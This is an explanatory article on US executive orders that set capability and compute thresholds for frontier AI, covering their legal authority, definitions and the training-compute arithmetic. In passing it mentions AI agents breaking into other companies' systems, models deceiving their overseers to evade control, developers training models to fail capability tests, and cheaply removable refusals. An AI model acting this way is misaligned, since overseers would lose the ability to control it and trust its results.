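# Capability thresholds for AI risk in national executive policy

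## What executive orders and capability thresholds are

An executive order is a written directive from the President of the United States to the executive branch, the departments and agencies that carry out federal law. Since 2023, presidents have used such orders to govern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 and President Donald Trump's of June 2026 both rely on a capability threshold, which is a level of measured or presumed ability above which a model counts as risky and a duty or review applies. Whether such a policy works depends partly on where the threshold is set and partly on what the government may lawfully require of a company whose model crosses it.

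### What an order can do, and to whom

No statute gives the president a general power to issue executive orders, and the Constitution does not mention them, though lawyers widely accept that the power exists. Within the executive branch, an order works much like an employer's instruction, and the president can use one to set agencies a task and a deadline. The president cannot instruct companies in the same way. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal effect only if it draws on a power granted by the Constitution or delegated by Congress, and that few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

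The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the order because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Courts still use the scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a concurring opinion. A president has the most power when Congress has authorised the act. The president's power is uncertain when Congress has been silent, and it is at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has legislated against the act. Truman's seizure fell in the last category because Congress had provided other ways to take over a plant and he had used none of them.

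Congress has not passed a general law requiring developers to test frontier models before release. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed such a requirement among proposed and draft bills. A president who wants to bind AI developers must therefore rely on a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose, and a company that objects can argue that the statute does not authorize the order. The company would normally sue the officials who carry out the order, because the ordinary law on court review of agency decisions does not cover the president.

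The outcome of such a suit is hard to predict. Richards notes that courts give presidents more room on national security and foreign affairs than on domestic business. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's limits on entry from certain countries, finding that the immigration statute gave the president broad discretion. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred federal contracts with employers who hired permanent replacements for lawful strikers. Orders on frontier models involve both areas, because the stated dangers concern national security but the duties fall largely on the domestic business of American companies.

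An order with no such statute behind it can still change how the government behaves. On 29 September 2026, Trump directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official documents. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order imposes nothing on private parties and carries no penalty, and the statutory definition of AI stays the same until Congress amends it.

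Orders are also easy to undo. They stay in force after the president who signed them leaves office, but unless Congress has written an order into law, a successor can revoke it by signing another, without consulting Congress. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that made most federal contractors post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush undid the revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's decision in 2009.

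Trump rescinded Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, just under fifteen months after it was issued. Some of what agencies had done under the order remained in place. A second Trump order, published at the end of that month (Federal Register, 2025), required officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind the ones that conflicted with the new policy. If they could not finish immediately, they were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

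### The three statutes

The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and require companies to put national-defence contracts ahead of other work. Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) cites the Act as a whole, without naming a section, when it directs the Commerce Department to make AI developers report on their models.

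The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate transactions involving foreign interests once he has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad. Biden relied on an emergency declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity when he directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud computing. The rules would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models on their machines.

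The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive goods or technology are sent abroad or shared with a foreign person, even one inside the United States. Commerce used the act on 12 June 2026 against two models from the developer Anthropic, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

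Two of these laws require some foreign connection. A developer that offers a model to the public online will have foreign users and may well have foreign staff, so a law about exports can come close to controlling a domestic release. The June licence requirement covered both foreign users and foreign staff, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

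### The parts of a threshold policy

A complete threshold policy has four parts: the capabilities the government fears, a trigger that brings a model or firm under the rule, a duty that then applies, and the legal authority to enforce that duty. The trigger is a fact that officials can check.

Older controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, have the same structure and are easier to follow. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries keeps common control lists that cover sensors, lasers, avionics and many other goods. Governments fear that a foreign military will put a laser in a weapon, for example, so the list publishes technical limits, such as output power. A manufacturer whose laser exceeds them must get a licence under its own country's export law before shipping it. The manufacturer can check whether the laser exceeds the limits by reading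 its own data sheet.

The Congressional Research Service uses the comparison with Wassenaar goods to explain Trump's June 2026 order. The comparison is useful but limited, because an AI model has no equivalent data sheet. Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly applicable model that shows, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and escape from human control. Since no specification lists such performance, the order also set a provisional trigger that anyone could calculate. Until the Commerce Department set a better one, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

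The definition and the reporting trigger therefore cover different sets of models. A small, efficient model that is good at hacking could meet the definition but fall below the reporting threshold, while the developer of a very large model with no dangerous skills would still have to report it.

Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), returns to measuring capability directly and narrows the list to advanced cyber capability. Officials are to build a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals-intelligence and code-breaking service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Because the test is secret, a developer, unlike the laser manufacturer, cannot check for itself whether its product crosses the line. It must ask the government,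 and the order provides a channel for doing so.

The June order places no binding duty on developers. They may choose to let officials examine a covered model first, for at most 30 days, and only then share it with other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service identifies three likely gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the problem. An enforceable rule would prevent the first, but the other two could still arise because they concern the quality of the test.

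The remaining 2026 instruments leave out different parts. The June export-control letter imposed a duty backed by a statute, but it named two models instead of setting a general trigger. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, sets no capability threshold and is not backed by statute. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the companies promise internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’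 accord* reports that no court can enforce these promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed to have the internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and set 31 January 2027 as the target for the first board-committee reviews.

### Capability, use and adoption

A capability threshold suits a danger that comes from what a model can do. If a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the danger exists wherever someone can use the model, and testing the model before release is a sensible way to look for that ability.

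Other harms depend on where people use a system. A modest program that sorts job applications can discriminate against thousands of applicants, yet no test for weapons knowledge would flag it. The natural trigger for regulating such harms is the setting, such as hiring, credit or medicine, and the natural party to hold responsible is often the employer, bank or hospital rather than the developer. Biden's order addressed these harms in its statement of principles, which named hiring, housing and healthcare as areas where AI had deepened discrimination, and promised to enforce existing consumer-protection law. It did not use a model's size or capability as the test for any of these harms.

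Other harms depend on how many people adopt a technology. One company that stops hiring junior programmers has little effect on wages, but if most companies do so within a couple of years, the effect could be large. An evaluator who tests the model in a laboratory cannot see this difference, because the model is the same in both cases. Biden's principles mentioned "harmful labor-force disruptions" and the risk that dominant firms would use their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against competitors, but set no threshold for either.

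One model can raise all of these problems. A strong coding model might find flaws in banking software, rank candidates for a job, and reduce the number of such jobs. Only its ability to find software flaws would bring it near the threshold in Trump's June order.

### Technical containment

The danger a capable model poses also depends on who can get access to it and what it can reach. Technical containment refers to measures that prevent the theft, misuse or unauthorised use of a dangerous capability. The most basic measure is securing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. A developer can also limit access to vetted customers, add safeguards that make the model refuse certain requests, and isolate the model from outside networks during training or testing.

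Biden's definition covered a model even if the developer released it with safeguards against dangerous use. The order does not give a reason, but an obvious one is that safeguards leave the underlying ability in place, and a thief who has the weights, or a skilled user, may be able to remove them. Developers therefore had to report who held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-team testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

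Trump's June order relies more on limited access, giving a small group of trusted partners a model early so they can strengthen their defences. It also requires the government to protect against leaks and disloyal insiders. That is prudent because each person or organisation given access is another target, and the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details gathered in federal systems could attract attackers.

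Isolation matters most before release, when a model may already be able to act on computers. The September accord includes a promise of controls to stop models from hacking or otherwise gaining unauthorized access to systems. It followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, according to a Reuters report cited by Hindustan Times.

### Timeline of the main US instruments

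| Date | Instrument | What it covers | What it requires or invites | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | Dual-use foundation models, with a provisional line at 10²⁶ training operations | Reports on training, security of weights and red-team results | Defense Production Act; emergency powers for the rules on foreign cloud customers |
| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 (Trump) | Executive Order 14110, among others | Rescinds it | A president's power to revoke earlier orders |
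| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 (Trump) | Covered frontier models, above a classified cyber threshold | Government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, by name | A licence before any export or transfer to a foreign person | Export Control Reform Act; controls later withdrawn |
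| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None; voluntary |

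## Which capabilities the orders call dangerous

Biden's 2023 order and Trump's June 2026 order both identify AI models by what they can do, but their definitions share almost no wording. Biden's is long and public, and gives three examples of danger. Trump's consists of the phrase "advanced cyber capabilities" and a secret process for deciding how advanced those capabilities must be.

### The 2023 definition, piece by piece

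Section 3(k) of Biden's order, as printed in the Federal Register, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that meets all of five conditions. The first four describe the type of model, and the fifth concerns danger.

The model must have been trained on broad data, such as much of the public internet, rather than on a narrow set such as chest X-rays alone. It must "generally" use self-supervision, which means it learns by predicting missing parts of raw data, such as the next word in a sentence, so nobody has to label the data by hand. It must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts.

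"Tens of billions" is not an exact figure. Qwen3.6-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026, has about 27 billion parameters and would probably qualify. A model with 5 billion would not, however capable it was. The size floor presumably kept university projects and small firms' products out of the definition, and it does little harm as long as small models are weak. In June 2026, Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, told R&D World in *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) that a small model "can't really independently conduct cybersecurity work". If that changes, a size floor will exclude some models with dangerous capabilities.

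The breadth requirement leaves a gap in biology. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) that narrow biological models are a clear near-term route to serious harm. Someone could take a system that searches for medicines and "run it in reverse" to search for poisons. Such a system is trained on narrow data for use in one field, so it does not meet the definition in section 3(k). Biden's order could cover some of these models only through its lower reporting threshold for biological data.

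The danger condition covers a model that shows, or could easily be modified to show, "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a "serious risk" to the country's security, its economy, or its people's health or safety. The order sets no numerical threshold for "high", "serious" or "easily". It gives three examples, introduced by "such as", so the list is not exhaustive.

The weapons example is a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Applying it means comparing what an untrained person can do with the model to what the same person can do with a library and a search engine. By that comparison, a model that recites textbook chemistry may make no difference. A model that helps only trained virologists would fall outside the example's wording, though an official could still include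 it under the general wording about serious risk.

The cyber example is a model that enables powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) across a wide range of targets. A tool that only looked for flaws, as software companies do every day in their own code, would not meet this description.

The example about human control is the hardest to interpret. It describes a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The evader could be a model that hides its conduct from the people running it, or a person who uses a model to avoid supervision. Because the example specifies deception or obfuscation, a model that broke out of its test environment through a software flaw, without hiding anything, would fit the cyber example better.

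In 2023 the definition mostly covered models that did not exist yet. Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, called all three risks "somewhat speculative" when the order came out, though he saw early signs of these abilities in the leading models of the time.

### Safeguards and open weights

Companies usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Scharre explains that the definition mentions easy modification because a few hundred dollars is often enough to train these refusals away, while training a foundation model can cost tens of millions. If the definition covered only a model's behavior on release, a developer could avoid it by adding refusals that a user could cheaply remove.

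The last sentence of section 3(k), under which a model counts even if its developer has fitted technical safeguards, makes the same point explicitly.

Section 3(k) treats models with the same abilities alike, whether or not their weights are public. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer or repair a safeguard that fails. Once the weights are public, the company can do none of this for the copies other people hold.

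The definition gives a careful company no credit for the controls that make its hosted model safer. This objection is fair but limited, because Biden's order used the definition mainly to decide who had to report to the government. Ignoring safeguards would have been much harder to defend if the order had used the definition to ban releases.

A developer could take a model outside the definition only by removing the ability itself, for example by keeping certain biological data out of training. Even then, the definition might still cover the model if someone could "easily" restore the ability. Retraining that costs a few hundred dollars is clearly easy, but the order gives no guidance on whether a month of work by a specialist team would count.

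### Economic security without an economic capability

Section 3(k) lists "national economic security" among the things a dangerous model might threaten, but none of its three examples is an economic capability, such as replacing workers, fixing prices or manipulating markets. The omission is noticeable because the order's opening paragraph warns that irresponsible use of AI could "displace and disempower workers" and stifle competition.

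The phrase probably came from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would badly damage security, national economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these. Biden's order adopts that definition two entries before section 3(k), which repeats the same list. The economic danger in the Act is the sudden failure of something like the payment system. A model that could crash the banks fits this easily, unlike one that gradually takes over office work.

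The definition fits mass automation poorly because it covers models that perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk, and processing an invoice is not a risky task. The harm would come from wide adoption. The order's principle on workers is better suited to that problem because it concerns how employers deploy AI in the workplace. An official could still have argued that mass automation threatens economic security, since the definition's list of examples is open.

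### "Advanced cyber capabilities"

Section 3(a) of Trump's June order makes "advanced cyber capabilities" the only test for a "covered frontier model". It sets no minimum size and does not require broad training data or a wide range of uses. On paper, a small specialised hacking model could qualify, although Biden's definition would have excluded it.

The order does not define "cyber capability." Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes the phrase to mean something like discovering or exploiting software vulnerabilities at scale. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* gives automated hacking and "sophisticated system-control tactics" as examples. Both are reasonable guesses, but they would produce different tests. A model that finds thousands of vulnerabilities without exploiting any meets Hickok's description but may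 not meet National Law Review's.

The June order also has no equivalent of Biden's sentence about safeguards. Officials could test a model with its refusals switched on or off, and section 3(a) does not specify which result counts. The results could differ greatly for a model that is skilled at hacking but usually refuses to do it. The choice would matter even more for an open-weight model, since users could remove the refusals.

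Another difference is that Biden's definition describes only a danger, while the government also wants people to have covered frontier models. Section 2 of the June order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software is useful to both the hospital and an attacker, so the designation is partly a way to decide who gets the model first.

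The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and that officials had until 1 August to do so. The public has not seen the result. In August, Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House did not plan to release details of its framework. It also cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt cheaper AI software. If that is right, officials have added limits based on developers' nationality and product price that are not in section 3(a). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer.

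Hickok acknowledges that a published benchmark could show adversaries which exploits the government can detect, which is a reason to keep the test secret. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, argues from the history of export controls that the government can publish a threshold without revealing the test. For decades, the government published limits such as the bit length of an encryption key, a rough measure of how hard the code is to break, but kept its own assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants an equivalent for AI, such as a public list of the automated cyber abilities that trigger a review. The list would be harder to write than a bit length because hacking skill has no single unit, but developers would learn more from even a rough list than from the present phrase.

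### Why cyber came first

In 2023 automated hacking was one of three speculative dangers. By June 2026 it had become a practical problem, largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave only to selected partners. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, in April the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. These are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses them.

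Anthropic's partners in a restricted programme called Project Glasswing produced more detailed results. R&D World reports that Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical, and its team judged the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Across about 50 partners, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws and wrote working exploits on its own. The Mozilla figure is the most reliable because it counts repairs, whereas a flagged flaw may turn out to be harmless or already known. All the results come from partners working with the model's developer.

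The June order does not name Mythos, but Tom's Hardware considers the connection clear. Officials had been weighing a pre-release review of models since at least the spring, and an early draft would have made it mandatory.

Also in April, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, because of biosecurity concerns. The order still left biology out, and its text gives no reason. One likely reason is that hacking is easier to test. An evaluator can run an exploit against a copy of the software, but testing whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen would require trials with people and careful limits on what they may do. Early access also helps more with software. A company that learns of a flaw in its browser can release a fix before attackers get the same model, but 30 days is too short to protect people against a pathogen.

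### From safety to security

The Congressional Research Service sees the June order as part of an "apparent shift" from AI safety under Biden to AI security under Trump. Its example of safety is building human values into AI systems, and its example of security is protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

The contrast is real but slightly overstated. Two of Biden's three examples, weapons and cyberattack, were already matters of national security. The threshold in the June order measures what a model could do to other people's computers, which Biden's definition also covered, rather than how well anyone protects an AI system from attack. The clearer change is that the definition no longer includes weapons or the evasion of human control.

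Trump's policy still included some provisions on control. Three days after the June order, he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the use of AI by national security agencies. The Congressional Research Service quotes its requirement that the systems they adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This standard applies to what the government uses, and does not bring a developer under review if its model deceives its overseers. The September accord brought back biological and chemical threats, along with controls on a model's own conduct, but only as voluntary promises.

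Both definitions also omit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their own successors while people do little of the work. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit duties for this capability. Biden's definition might cover a model that did this deceptively, but a model that did it openly, on its developer's instructions, would match none of the three examples.

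### Four imagined models

Suppose four models each have 100 billion parameters, were trained on broad data by self-supervision, and can do many kinds of work. All four meet the descriptive conditions in Biden's order and differ only in their most notable ability.

| Imagined model | Dual-use foundation model (2023)? | Covered frontier model (2026)? |
|---|---|---|
| Helps novices make a dangerous pathogen | Yes, if it substantially lowers the barrier for them | No, unless it also has advanced cyber capabilities |
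| Finds and exploits software flaws | Yes, if its attacks are powerful and work on a wide range of targets | Probably, but the answer depends on a classified threshold and the NSA director's decision |
| Deceives the people who oversee it | Yes, if the deception lets it escape their control or oversight | No, however well it deceives them |
| Replaces clerical workers | Doubtful; "national economic security" is the only possible basis | No |

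If the hacking model's developer compresses it to 5 billion parameters and it keeps its skill, it falls outside the 2023 definition but could still be a covered frontier model. If the developer trains it to refuse to carry out attacks, it stays within the 2023 definition, but nobody outside the government can say whether it would meet the 2026 test.

Frontier models are seldom capable in only one field. A general model that can guide a novice through laboratory work may well also be good enough at programming to meet the cyber threshold. The government would then have early access to a model with a dangerous biological ability, but under an order that calls on officials to assess only its cyber abilities. A specialist model is more likely to go unnoticed. GPT-Rosalind, for instance, could provide detailed information about pathogens and remain below any threshold for hacking.

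### A new name and a proposed definition

Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 renames AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents. In a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the White House argues that the old name implies that the technology merely imitates human intelligence and that the new one conveys what it can do.

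The order's new term, "Super Intelligence", does not set a capability threshold, although the name suggests one. The order's text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. The statute covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Biden's order used the same statutory definition for AI. This definition is broad enough that even a spam filter currently counts as "Super Intelligence" under the new order.

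The president uses the phrase for the whole field of AI. This invites confusion because, as *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) notes, it was already a technical term. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Six days before Trump signed the order, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a proposal by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban companies from building such a system.

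The order may have a more lasting effect through section 3(b), which gave the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit draft legislation with a new federal definition of AI. He must assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition, and propose matching changes to other statutes. The new definition is to reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section, such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. These are vague benefits, and it is hard to see how an official could use them to distinguish a risky model from a harmless one, or a frontier model from simple software.

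If Congress adopted a new definition, it could change the reach of existing laws. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence” And Signals Potential Federal Legislative* lists the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act among the statutes that might be affected, along with the laws behind federal AI standards and research. A new definition would not automatically change the threshold in the June order, which is based on cyber capabilities and the order's own term, "covered frontier model". The September order also does not change the wording of earlier presidential actions.

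The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026. News coverage up to 4 December does not indicate that Kratsios delivered the proposal, and no text appears to be public. He may have submitted it privately. Arnold & Porter noted in early November that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be made public.

Trump kept pressing for the term "super intelligence". In a post on the day of the deadline, he claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported that neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details. A binding rule would probably require a formal rulemaking and could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The definition itself needs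 an act of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, so a proposal from Trump's adviser would need Democratic votes.

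## Computing power as a stand-in for capability

The definition in Biden's order describes a dangerous model, but in October 2023 officials could not have used it to identify which companies had to report. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports, while the agencies assigned to build tests for dangerous abilities had 270. In the meantime, Section 4.2(b) based the reporting requirement on provisional thresholds for compute, the amount of arithmetic a computer performs.

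### The three interim figures

Besides the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for general models, the text in the Federal Register sets one of 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as the letter codes of DNA or proteins. A company also had to report a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second if the machines were in one data centre and a network of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them. The thresholds for models are total numbers of operations, while the threshold for clusters is a speed.

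The order does not explain why it uses 10²⁶ instead of half or double that number. The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticizes this omission in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), having found no justification for the chosen figure in any policy that used a compute threshold. Officials were most likely aiming at the next generation of models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how developers train their models, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same threshold, and its supporters meant to cover the models that would follow GPT-4, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

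Under the order, a cloud company would have to report a foreign customer's training run only if the run both needed more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster that met the hardware conditions. Read literally, this rule let a customer avoid a report by splitting the work between two data centres, each slower than 10²⁰ operations per second. An American developer who split a run the same way still had to report the model, because the threshold for developers did not depend on where the machines were.

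### Counting the operations

For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies a value by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

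Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. With 42 trillion tokens, the total is 1.008 × 10²⁶, and the developer has to report. Epoch AI makes a similar calculation when it knows the parameter and token counts, and arrives at 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

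The two imagined models differ by 5 per cent in their training data, and a user would probably not notice. A developer close to the threshold could therefore stay under it by giving up almost nothing, while one at three times the threshold would have to give up a much better model.

Close to the threshold, the result also depends on what counts as training. After the main run, called pre-training, developers adjust a model's behaviour with further rounds of post-training. Post-training once took about 1 per cent of the total computation, but Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 per cent. If the 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the example were 90 per cent of the total, the full count would be about 1.07 × 10²⁶, over the threshold. The order does not specify which stages to include. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler of the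 Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford propose counting only pre-training, partly because other companies often adjust a model again after its release and nobody could keep updating the count. The European Union's AI Act suggests counting everything before deployment.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list other unsettled cases, such as a training run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or a model that generates the training data for another. A regulator could write a rule for each, but the rules would be intricate and would need revision as methods changed.

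Hooker raises a similar problem about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters might use 50 billion of them on each token and be trained on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations if only the active parameters are counted, and 2.4 × 10²⁶ if all of them are. Hooker recommends counting every expert because they all contribute to performance. The order's wording fits the lower number better, since it refers to the computing power the developer used, and inactive parameters add nothing to that.

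The hardware figure is easier to interpret. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second performs 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training never reaches full speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40 per cent of full speed, the same run takes about 29 days. The order therefore required companies to report any facility that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month.

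That was a very large facility in 2023. Heim and Koessler put the speed of Nvidia's A100 chip at 312 trillion operations per second, so a company would need about 320,000 A100s. It would need fewer of the newer chips. The count also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, because the same chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers. The order does not specify a precision.

### The case for counting compute

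Heim and Koessler defend compute mainly as a practical choice. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, because it has already chosen the number of parameters and the amount of training data, whereas a hacking test requires an existing model. A government can therefore ask for strong security while the weights are still being made.

Compute is also hard to hide. Cloud companies can check how much a customer used without seeing its data or its design. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, whereas one who wants a low score on a capability test may be able to train the model to fail.

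A high threshold also spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate, on fairly optimistic assumptions, that renting the chips for 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, and for 10²⁵ about $7 million. Few universities or start-ups could pay $70 million.

The evidence linking compute to danger comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its errors in predicting text. Models that make fewer errors are usually more capable, and more capable models can make misuse more harmful. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

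Epoch AI estimated the training compute of several models from their benchmark scores alone, then compared the estimates with the known figures. They were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP from one trained with 10²⁶, but too rough to separate two models just either side of a threshold.

### Better algorithms

The oldest objection is that researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ ÷ 27) three years later. The newer model would then fall far below an unchanged threshold of 10²⁶.

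*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, but the rate is uncertain, with a range of roughly five to fourteen months. Over three years, the compute needed would fall about 6-fold at the slow end of that range and about 150-fold at the fast end.

| Time for the required compute to halve | Improvement per year | Compute needed after three years |
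|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10²³ |

The highest result is about 25 times the lowest, so a regulator who wanted to lower the threshold in step with progress would not know how far to lower it. Lowering it that way would also bring start-ups and academic laboratories under the threshold's rules. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of the $70 million run to about $1 million in three years. A threshold low enough to cover that run would cover these smaller groups too.

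Hooker argues that small models already outperform much larger ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among those with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The comparison exaggerates the point a little, because a small model can make up for its size with more data. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Falcon still lost despite using about five times as much compute, but that gap is much smaller than the more than 22-fold difference in parameters.

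A government looking for new dangers cares most about the best current model, and the record in the period Hooker discusses favours compute as a guide to which model that is. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies to such examples that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, even if some smaller models beat some larger ones. Better algorithms make a fixed threshold a poor guide to which models have an existing ability, but they weaken it less as an early warning of new abilities, because the richest developers benefit from them too.

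### Distillation and reuse

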